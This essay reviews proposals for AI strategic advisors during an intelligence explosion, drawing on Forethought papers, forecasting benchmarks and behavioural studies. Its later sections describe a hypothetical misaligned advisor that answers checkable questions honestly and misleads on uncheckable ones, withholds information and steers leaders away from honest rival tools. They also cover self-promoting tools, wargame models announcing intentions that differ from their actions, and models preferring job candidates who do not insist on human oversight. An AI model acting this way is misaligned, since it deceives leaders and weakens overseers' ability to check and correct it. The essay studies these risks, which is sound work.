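# Relying on AI Advice for Strategy During an Intelligence Explosion

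## Why would leaders need AI advice during an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, so AI capabilities and technology advance far faster than before. It could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Political leaders and heads of AI companies might then face decades' worth of new weapons, industries and political ideas within a few years. One proposal is that they rely on AI advisors, which are AI systems that inform or recommend decisions that humans still make.

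Much of the thinking about this proposal comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford. According to its *About us* page, private donors fund its work on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its agenda goes back to a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who both trained as philosophers. According to their Forethought profiles, MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford before joining Forethought, and Moorhouse had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, and at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

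*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that human decision-making would struggle to keep up. Its "grand challenges" are the developments that would then force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. They include AI takeover, engineered pandemics, seizure of power by a small group, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

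### A century of progress in ten years

Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in early 2025 AI research effort, measured as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution, was growing about 25-fold a year. They calculated this by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year.

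While AI contributes little to research, even 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort adds little to the total. The effect becomes large once AI contributes about as much as humans do. If the two contributions are equal, then a year later human effort has grown by 4% and AI effort 25-fold, making the total thirteen times as large. Human effort alone, growing at 4% a year, would take about eighteen years to double.

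The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use all progress in training to make copies cheaper and none to make them smarter, which probably makes the figure too low. It also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies, which the authors acknowledge is open to disagreement.

Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field uses up the easy ones, and people who work in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a model from growth economics. In that model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI reaches parity with human researchers, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own improvement. Research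 effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress at current rates.

### Thirty-one hours for the Cuban Missile Crisis

To show what this would mean for leaders, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed the launch of a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only twenty-four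 hours to decide, the American course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Acceleration is dangerous when it is uneven, with technology speeding up while human brains and the institutions built around them do not. Taken literally, the replay would also make thinking, talking and travelling ten times faster, so Kennedy would have had just as much time as before and history would have come out the same. The paper therefore offers another version, in which the century's technology arrives on its usual dates but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

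An intelligence explosion would not speed everything up equally. Official calendars, for example, can delay urgent decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting of the US drug regulator on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice may have been part of the reason. Within science, mathematics and computer science would advance faster than drug trials and particle physics, which depend on slow experiments.

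MacAskill also expects governments to fall behind companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he predicted that private firms could soon let AI run much of their business, while data-privacy concerns and procurement would hold governments back. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would provide nearly enough extra capacity.

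Leaders are interested in AI advice because an AI advisor can read and compare far more in 31 hours than a human staff can, and it gets faster as the technology does. AI advice removes only part of the delay, since a person still has to understand the recommendation and an institution still has to act on it.

### Why not let superintelligence solve the rest?

One could argue that the only problem that needs work now is alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers or users intend rather than conflicting aims of its own. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other challenges would never come up, while people could ask an aligned one to deal with them.

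MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, investing more in manual searches for drug candidates today has limited value. They think work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping human preferences can mostly wait too, since both will probably arrive late, although they would still like a few people to learn these fields.

Other challenges arrive before good AI advice is available. AI could damage public reasoning before anyone has AI competent to manage the damage. A group inside a government or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to seize power. That group would then control superintelligence once it exists, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. The authors expect this danger earlier than takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help willing humans who already hold some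 power than to take over on its own. Leaders could sometimes postpone a challenge until better advice is available. For example, they could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave open the question of who owns other star systems.

Some opportunities to address a challenge also close before the challenge arrives. States are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how far they build up drone armies later. A 2025 paper predicted major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, when the last significant one was already nearly sixty years old.

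Leaders would also need AI advice because institutions change slowly. New treaties and agencies can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so voters and boards will already have chosen whoever is in office at the decisive moment. Those leaders' background knowledge also matters, because a minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion during one has to learn about it while making decisions.

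Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a state would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same, but the gamble leaves the state with nothing four times in five. Both sides might therefore want the deal beforehand, but once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Even if both had signed, the winner might not keep the deal, and they concede that making such promises credible is very hard.

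Some parts of this case are stronger arguments for AI advisors than others. Early challenges are a reason to get good advice sooner, but treaties on space and bargains over future power are more a reason to negotiate now, with whatever advice is already available.

### When the advice comes, how it behaves and who gets it

Even a leader who plans to rely on superintelligent advice has useful work to do beforehand, because that work can change the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three things that early work could change.

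Developers can make useful advice available sooner by collecting data on a field, defining the questions clearly and building the software that lets a model work on them. Gaining a few months could mean that the AI advisor is ready before the problem arises. Governments also have delays to remove. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest publicly available models. Slowing the intelligence explosion would also help, since decisions would then come later relative to the advice, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he recommends slowing it. Leaders may also distrust the advice, or follow only the advice they already like.

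The kind of advice AI will give is also undecided. An advisor could confirm a politician's existing views or press the politician to question them. It could help with plans for narrow personal gain, or refuse and advise only on aims that benefit society. Developers settle much of this in a model spec, a written statement of how their AI should behave, and norms set in early specs could carry over to superintelligent advisors. Developers need to decide hard cases in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Developers would have to decide how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

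The best AI advice could go to the heads of a few companies, to one country's elite, or to almost everyone. The authors favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons, because a small group with advice that nobody else has would be hard to hold to account.

### Is the speed-up really coming?

All of this depends on a large acceleration, and by late 2026 AI had automated a good deal of AI research without yet setting off an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who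 include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Forethought's Tom Davidson, judge that the productivity gains are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching the level that would.

A common objection is that research keeps getting harder. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that "a century of progress" means whatever the world would otherwise have reached by 2125, so the definition already accounts for the slowdown. It doesn't tell us how much effort that progress would take, a question the 600-fold estimate better addresses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, argues that it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers had a negligible effect.

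It is less certain whether AI progress would feed on itself. Economists use the letter r for, roughly, the number of times software performance doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of acceleration at about even. Chan and colleagues cite later central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on limited data. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The main reason to doubt this forecast is that computing power may be too scarce. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this. A century of progress in a decade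 does not require such a loop, but it does require AI that can do a researcher's job.

A harder problem for the 2025 paper is that much research needs equipment, physical labour and experiments that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field, and that abundant AI labour could design far better experiments. To be safe, they raise the required growth in AI research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still well below the ten million-fold growth in their conservative scenario. But the 10,000-fold figure is an assumption, and averaging across fields can mislead. If a decade of research completed mathematics but did not advance biology, it might count as a century of progress without giving leaders many new weapons to deal with. MacAskill said in the interview that mastering all of mathematics might matter less to the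 world than the atomic bomb did.

The objection MacAskill takes most seriously is that governments could refuse to go this fast. After the scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins in China, there was a global outcry and He went to prison, and no country has chosen to clone humans. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that similar social resistance could delay the explosion, but that the pressure to proceed would build as the technology became cheaper and more countries could use it. AI advice is so attractive because leaders would be short of time, and a delay would give them more.

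Another objection is that if misaligned AI is likely to take over, preparing for anything else is a distraction, even if the speed-up happens. MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, and says that people who put the risk of takeover at 70% also support the wider agenda. At a 70% risk, the other challenges matter in 30% of futures, compared with 90% at a 10% risk, so preparing for them is still about a third as valuable on the more pessimistic view. This reply fails against anyone who thinks humanity can avoid takeover only by never building superintelligence, because then there are hardly any futures in which leaders can consult a superintelligent advisor.

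## What advisors does Forethought want built, and is building them a good idea?

Forethought set out the tools it wants in March 2025. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) look for AI applications that would lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. They group the most promising ones by use: working out what is coming and what to do about it, agreeing on a plan, and dealing with particular dangers.

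### Tools for knowing, agreeing and acting

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt use the term "epistemic applications" for tools that help people work out what is coming, and these are the closest to an AI advisor. Forecasting systems would give leaders more time to prepare for a new technology. If their track record were strong enough, they could also help rivals talk to each other. Two governments that disagree about how soon a weapon will arrive will struggle to negotiate over it, and a forecaster that both trust could bring their expectations closer together.

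AI could also check facts on a large scale and rate other AI systems for truthfulness, so that people know which sources to rely on. More speculatively, AI could help with philosophy. A government can't learn from forecasts what it owes to digital minds, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that humanity could make a catastrophic moral error without noticing.

Cheap AI labour would allow some routines that no human staff has time for. For example, a tool could compare every new piece of information with everything an organisation already believes and flag where its strategy needs rethinking.

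Tools for reaching agreement include automated negotiators, which could search through far more possible deals than diplomats can and handle each side's secrets in confidence. AI could also inspect arms without leaking what it sees. That might make deals such as MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined US-China bargain easier to trust. But a small clique could use these tools to gain and keep power. A tool that makes promises binding does the same for threats, which could start a race to extort others. It could also commit humanity to choices it made before it was wise enough to make them.

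The tools for particular dangers would mostly do work rather than give advice. They include automated alignment research, stronger computer security, and screening to stop people from synthesising pandemic viruses.

### Why a few months could matter

Companies tend to build valuable products soon after the technology allows it, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect extra effort to make any tool available decades sooner. It might gain only weeks or a few months for fashionable or lucrative products, but many months or even years for tools that have few paying customers or that people find hard to imagine.

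A few months could still be enough to change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can design a pandemic virus would arrive in June, and AI that can reliably detect such designs in September. Speeding up the detector by four months would put it first, in May, but that would do little good if laboratories needed until autumn to install it. The argument works best when the two capabilities would arrive close together. If the detector lagged by two years, a gain of four months would shorten the dangerous period but not remove it.

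Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a tool's development. One is to collect data and write tests. Records of past mistakes could help developers train an advisor to catch similar ones, and researchers' working notes could help AI learn how research is done. Good tests help because developers can use them to train a model automatically, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Training on the best test for this purpose would improve the intended skill but few others.

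Developers can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worthwhile if it comes at a critical time or helps produce better training data.

The allocation of computing power will matter more as AI takes over research. A company will then be able to change its research priorities by moving computing power between projects, so persuading the few people who control that computing power could be very valuable.

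Finally, factors other than AI will hold back some tools. Users may need a simpler interface, a brand they trust or better protection for their data, and institutions may need to prepare before they can adopt new tools quickly.

### What would such an advisor do?

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) presents early ideas for tools that developers could build with near-term AI. Of these, "deep briefing" is the closest to an advisor for a busy minister or chief executive. *Design Sketches* (2026), the part of the series on tools for making better decisions, compares it to a chief of staff who can prepare in moments what would take a team of analysts days.

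The system first asks the user about the decision and what matters to them, and reads their email and other files for background. It then looks for historical precedents and works out who cares about the outcome, why, and how much power they have. It generates options, looks for their weak points and improves them. If information is missing, the system finds it or adds "find out more" to the list of options. The user gets a short brief that compares the best options and marks how confident the system is about each point. They can expand any part of it, or change an assumption and run the analysis again.

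The two main difficulties Forethought expects are that people find it hard to put everything relevant about their situation into words, and that AI does worse when a case depends on unusual details. The second is a serious limitation in an intelligence explosion, because few of the decisions would be standard.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes "scenario planning on tap", which would let leaders explore what might follow from a decision. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system identifies the main actors. AI then plays each actor, as in a role-playing game, while a "game master" judges what their choices lead to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how likely the main outcomes are and where a small change could alter the result.

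Such a tool is harder to check than a forecaster, which developers can score once the predicted events happen and then train on its record. Developers cannot fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A bias in the game master would affect every run, so hundreds of runs could give the same wrong result. Developers could test the method on historical events, using models trained only on text from before those events, but that would not prove that it works for a world with superintelligence. Forethought still thinks the tool could help people consider more possibilities.

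Leaders would also have to want the help. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from a tool that questions their thinking may be the least likely to use it, particularly decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

### An advisor, not a decision-maker

An advisor also needs rules for how to treat the person it advises. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by Tom Davidson, proposes text that developers could put in a model spec, including the line "You are a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker."

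Under Davidson's rules, the AI asks questions when it lacks context and gives a recommendation when the user wants one and it knows enough. It points out options the user has missed and biases that anyone in their position might have. If a decision is unusually important, it can ask whether the user should be making it quickly, alone or with the information they have. It should hold back if the user has a clear question and would find this annoying, but hold back less when the stakes are high.

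The AI may also raise the interests of wider society, as long as it does so openly. In one of Davidson's examples, an aide to a US senator asks which health bills to prioritise, wanting ones that can pass and will be popular in the senator's state. The AI answers using those criteria, then separately mentions that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously even though it offers little political benefit.

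When the AI disagrees, it should say so, give its reason, and then help anyway, unless helping would break its separate rules against causing harm. Voicing disagreement is meant to prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Should the company pause?

Davidson's most detailed test concerns the chief executive of a leading AI company. The safety team has seen worrying behaviour in the latest model. It can neither prove nor rule out that the model is systematically deceptive, and it recommends a pause until there are better tools for examining the model's inner workings. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and are apparently not pausing. The chief executive is sure that the company takes safety more seriously than these competitors do.

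In the answer Davidson wants, the AI says that it cannot tell the chief executive what is right. It says that the safety team's warning and the worry about less careful rivals are both serious. It then suggests alternatives to simply pausing or continuing. The company could publish its findings or take them to the government. The chief executive could call the heads of the rival companies, since the rumours may be wrong and the rivals may privately have the same concerns. The company could also pause for 90 days, with criteria for resuming.

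The AI then warns that the belief that the company has a better safety culture is flattering and hard to verify, and that nobody likes losing to competitors. These biases could lead the chief executive to keep going despite any warning signs. The AI therefore asks under what conditions they would pause alone, and suggests publishing the answer. It also recommends involving the board, outside auditors and people likely to disagree, and asks whether the chief executive is exhausted.

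ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly gave detailed analyses of the strategic situation and advice on what to do. They rarely questioned how the chief executive was making the decision or mentioned biases, and Davidson judged their answers "fairly bad". They did better in the case of the senator's aide, where a couple of them mentioned the pandemic bill's benefits, though only in passing.

This is weak evidence about how well AI advises leaders. Davidson spent a couple of days on the exercise and calls the conclusions very tentative. It covered only four scenarios, one of them about an ordinary career change, and Davidson wrote both the questions and the ideal answers used for grading. Someone who thinks a chief executive mainly needs a quick, thorough strategic analysis could have graded the same responses quite differently. Davidson also judged the three systems together, as they were in April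 2026, so the results don't show which was best. Before using the draft text, Davidson would want to check that it doesn't make AI less helpful with everyday questions.

Consulting more people also takes time, which leaders in an intelligence explosion would lack. Davidson addresses this in a scenario where an OpenAI executive must divide computing power among several teams and says there is no time for a longer process. The AI recommends a meaningful increase for alignment research and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefits to society. The executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to justify giving the team very little. The AI disagrees, then helps write an honest explanation. An advisor that follows these rules can make a leader reconsider, but the decision goes ahead if the leader isn't persuaded.

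### Would companies build these tools anyway?

In 2025 Zershaaneh Qureshi set out the main objections to this work in an 80,000 Hours article, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. The article is not a fully independent assessment, because it draws extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper and Vaintrob gave Qureshi input.

Qureshi argues that people who want to do good aren't wasting their time on decision-making tools, even though AI companies are already racing to build models that reason well, because technology often sits unused for years. The science behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID was proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. If society waits, good advisors might come after human-level AI, too late to prevent a catastrophe. The market also neglects some uses. There is much less money in tools for ethical reasoning than in financial forecasts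 for traders.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes more to this objection. Outside projects may only replace work that companies would have done, and automation may later make the same work almost effortless. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that even a short-lived lead can be vital if it comes at the right moment. This is a better argument for collecting data and writing tests, which can stay useful after a particular model is replaced, than for building a general briefing tool. Forethought also accepts that specialised tools may be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case it would be best to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

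### Could they make things worse?

Work on better advisors could attract more money to AI and make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Forecasting skill, for example, might help an AI plan how to take power from humans. Qureshi thinks the effect on investment would be tiny next to the billions companies already spend, and suggests choosing safer projects such as fact-checking. If the tools help enough, some acceleration might be worth it.

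Choosing safe projects is harder when the aim is strategic advice. In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter about automating conceptual research, which relies more on theory and judgement than on experiments, and called speeding this up "somewhat fraught" because it contributes to dangerous technologies, but probably good overall, including for research on large strategic questions. Strategic advisors need to think well about new situations where nobody can check the answer, and an AI plotting to seize power may need much the same ability. A modest push to develop it could therefore change whether useful advisors or dangerous AIs come first, but it could also speed up both.

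Bad actors with better forecasting and negotiation tools than everyone else could gain an unfair advantage, or even seize power. Qureshi replies that few people are malicious and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failure to cooperate, which the tools would reduce. But one well-placed group would be enough for a power grab, so it matters less that such groups are rare. Qureshi's stronger reply is that wide access would stop any single group from getting too far ahead.

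Wide access to strategic tools will take deliberate effort. Forethought expects their main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, at least at first. If the tools keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest users will get the best foresight. Forethought still guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, but says people should revisit this judgement.

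### How many people should work on this?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the tools become important. They argue that each person could direct a large amount of AI labour, and that many people can work on tools at once, while in politics they compete for a few positions of influence. Their figure covers all the tools in their paper, including automated alignment research, not just advisors.

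80,000 Hours would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work in the field, but only "sometimes" recommends the work. It is unsure which projects would help and expects some to have little effect or do harm. It also sees few existing jobs, so it mainly wants people with good judgement who can start their own projects. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that Forethought is more optimistic and that its own view may underrate the field. The two figures are closer than they look if the field is small, since 300 people would be 30% of a field of a thousand. Neither organisation has measured how much sooner a useful advisor would arrive if more people worked on it.

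## How could leaders come to trust the wrong advice?

Leaders can't check most strategic advice before they act on it, so they need some other reason to trust an AI advisor. MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that an AI could earn trust on questions people can't check through a good record on questions they can. They also hoped that users would favour honest models, giving developers a reason to build them. Evidence from 2026 partly supports the hope about track records, but it supports the hope about users much less.

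### How good are AI forecasters?

Forecasting is a good test of the first hope, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

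The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none had clearly beaten it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to show that either side is better. Four of the ten professionals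 still beat every individual bot.

AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans on ordinary questions. A leader could get hundreds of forecasts from them in the time a team of superforecasters would need for one.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Tournament questions are typically about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Leaders more often need to know what will happen if they choose one policy rather than another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters.

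Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that companies which pause training are more likely to have a serious accident the next year. Companies might be pausing because they have seen warning signs, in which case pausing does not cause accidents and may prevent some. An AI could try to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of other circumstances by forecasting every combination of the relevant ones. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for an AI. Nobody has shown how well this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

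Forecasters also do unusually badly on AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year, and AI did solve one. One such surprise proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress is the subject on which leaders would most need good forecasts.

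A model's behaviour can also change with the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at once and announced intentions that didn't have to match their actions. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in any of the games.

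These games suggest that officials who test an AI advisor in calm conditions may learn little about how it behaves under a deadline, and an intelligence explosion would bring many deadlines. The games do not show that an AI would advise a president to launch a nuclear attack, since the models were playing a game with a winner rather than advising anyone, and each model played each rival only six times.

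Misalignment is a more basic problem for the track-record argument. A good record on checked answers supports trust in unchecked ones only if the AI produces both in the same way. A power-seeking AI has a reason to be accurate whenever people can check its answers and to mislead them only when they can't. Testing it on more forecasting questions would not expose it, because it would answer honestly any question whose answer people can check.

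### When nobody can check the answer

Advice can also go wrong without anyone plotting. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what will happen when AI does most of the work of building AI tools for epistemics, which help people find out what is true. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, and the hard part would be knowing which ones to trust.

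To improve a tool, developers need ground truth, an independent way to tell whether an answer was right. Coding agents are so good partly because developers can test whether a program works. There is no similar test for whether a new concept clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. Developers can reward answers that people find helpful, but a model can raise that score by becoming more persuasive as well as more accurate. The difference between persuasiveness and accuracy matters more the harder developers train on the score. The result could be epistemic misalignment, in which a tool tends to steer beliefs away from the truth without its users noticing.

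Human experts could grade the answers instead. But as AI makes the rest of development cheap and fast, human grading becomes the slow and expensive part, so developers will be tempted to let AI grade too. Then someone has to check the AI grader, perhaps with another AI. Forethought calls this a regress problem, because small errors in the first grader could shrink or grow as the process continues, and nobody yet knows how to make sure they shrink.

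Many AI models may make the same errors, for example in business advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven leading models to choose between opposing strategies, 50 times each. Almost all favored distinctive products over low prices, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The researchers call this "trendslop" and attribute it to fashionable business writing in the training data.

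The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts, and more than 15,000 others with different descriptions of the company. Adding context changed the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average. Reversing the order of the options made the fashionable answer 19% less likely, although the order has nothing to do with which strategy is better.

The study did not measure whether the advice was bad. It didn't follow any real companies, and distinctive products may well be the better choice for a company the AI knows little about. A forced choice between two options is also a crude version of what an advisor would do. The shared preferences matter more for a leader who asks a second AI to check the first, or a developer who uses one AI to grade another. If both AIs have learned to favor the same fashionable ideas, their agreement is weak evidence that the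 advice is good.

Moral questions are even harder. Forethought gives the example of humanity handing the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating conscious ones. It credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, with raising this concern in terms of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but philosophers have no agreed test for a good argument. Nobody can say precisely what humans are doing when they reason well about ethics, so developers don't know what to train an AI to do. If they train it on human approval, it may learn to write philosophy that is convincing rather than correct.

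Humans have always made moral decisions without such a test, but they often had generations to notice their mistakes, and some of the decisions in an intelligence explosion would be hard to reverse. An AI might also pick up good philosophical judgement from human writing, much as people do, but nobody would have a reliable way to confirm that it had.

### Would users notice?

Users can favour honest models only if they can recognise them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one.

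People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71% right when it was correct and about 32% when it was wrong. Participants who asked it and got a wrong answer followed that answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though around half its answers were wrong.

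Following the chatbot was reasonable on average. These figures imply that it would help people if it were right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) similarly notes that deferring can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. However, participants were worryingly bad at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

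In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20%. Leaders have strong incentives too, but they rarely get immediate feedback on a strategic decision, and some never learn whether the alternative would have worked better.

The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, not ministers with expert staff. Many people would have given the same wrong answers on their own, which probably made those answers easier to accept. We therefore can't infer much from these experiments about how often a leader would follow bad advice on a treaty. But they do show that people can use a dishonest tool without noticing that it is dishonest, so there is less reason to expect the market to reward honesty.

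### Influence without special persuasion

A misaligned advisor could gain a leader's trust without being unusually persuasive. It would start by doing well on tasks the leader can check. The leader would then give it more work, such as summarising meetings and choosing which documents are worth reading. The AI could then change decisions just by leaving information out. Officials who relied on it would get more done than cautious colleagues, so they would have a reason to believe it was trustworthy.

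A misaligned AI could steer leaders through many pieces of advice, none of which would need to be disastrous on its own. For instance, it might give a leader plausible reasons to stop using an honest rival advisor. Together, many such choices could make the misalignment much harder to discover or address.

One AI system could advise thousands of officials and also handle much of the information they use to decide whether to trust it. Politicians have always depended on human experts whose work they could not check, and democracies have survived, but a human expert usually influences only a few decision-makers, who can consider the expert's motives and consult people who disagree. Developers might restrict what an AI says on the most important questions, such as whether AI is misaligned, though that helps only if the restrictions work. The danger of misplaced trust is greatest with AI that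 makes decisions at least as well as the best humans, because leaders would then be tempted to ask it about everything. No experiment has yet tested for this danger with real leaders over months or years.

### Why bad tools could stay in use

People adopt tools they trust, and a tool seems more trustworthy when many people use it. This can lead to trust lock-in, where people keep trusting a tool that does not deserve it because its wide use and its recommendations of itself keep rivals out. According to Forethought, someone with a political agenda could build a tool that claims to be neutral. A more likely case is a mediocre tool that arrives early and, for commercial reasons, praises itself and criticises its competitors.

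Hiring could reinforce the effect. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite the personal introductions in 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, keeping the qualifications the same. All seven models they tested preferred a candidate with a neutral attitude to one who stressed checking AI's work and keeping humans in charge. An organisation that lets AI screen applicants could therefore end up with fewer of the people most likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

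Mao and colleagues also simulated company boards. A board of AI-trusting members approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, while a sceptical board approved 14.9%. Both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. The simulation is weaker evidence because every board member was a copy of GPT-4o instructed to hold a certain attitude, so the results may only show that the model followed instructions. In more realistic comparisons, differences in candidates' qualifications also limited the effect of attitude on hiring.

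Relying on AI for a long time can also weaken people's judgement, which Forethought calls epistemic dependency. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. If the same happened to a leader's staff, they would be less able to notice a bad AI advisor and less willing to switch it off.

### Ignoring good advice

Leaders can also trust AI too little. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. With no time limit, they got about 52% of the puzzles right, while frequent users got 80% right when the chatbot was correct. With thirty seconds per puzzle, the figures were 34% and 71%. But when the chatbot was wrong, the people who avoided it did much better than frequent users. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other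 ways, but the results suggest that rejecting good advice lowers accuracy more when time is short.

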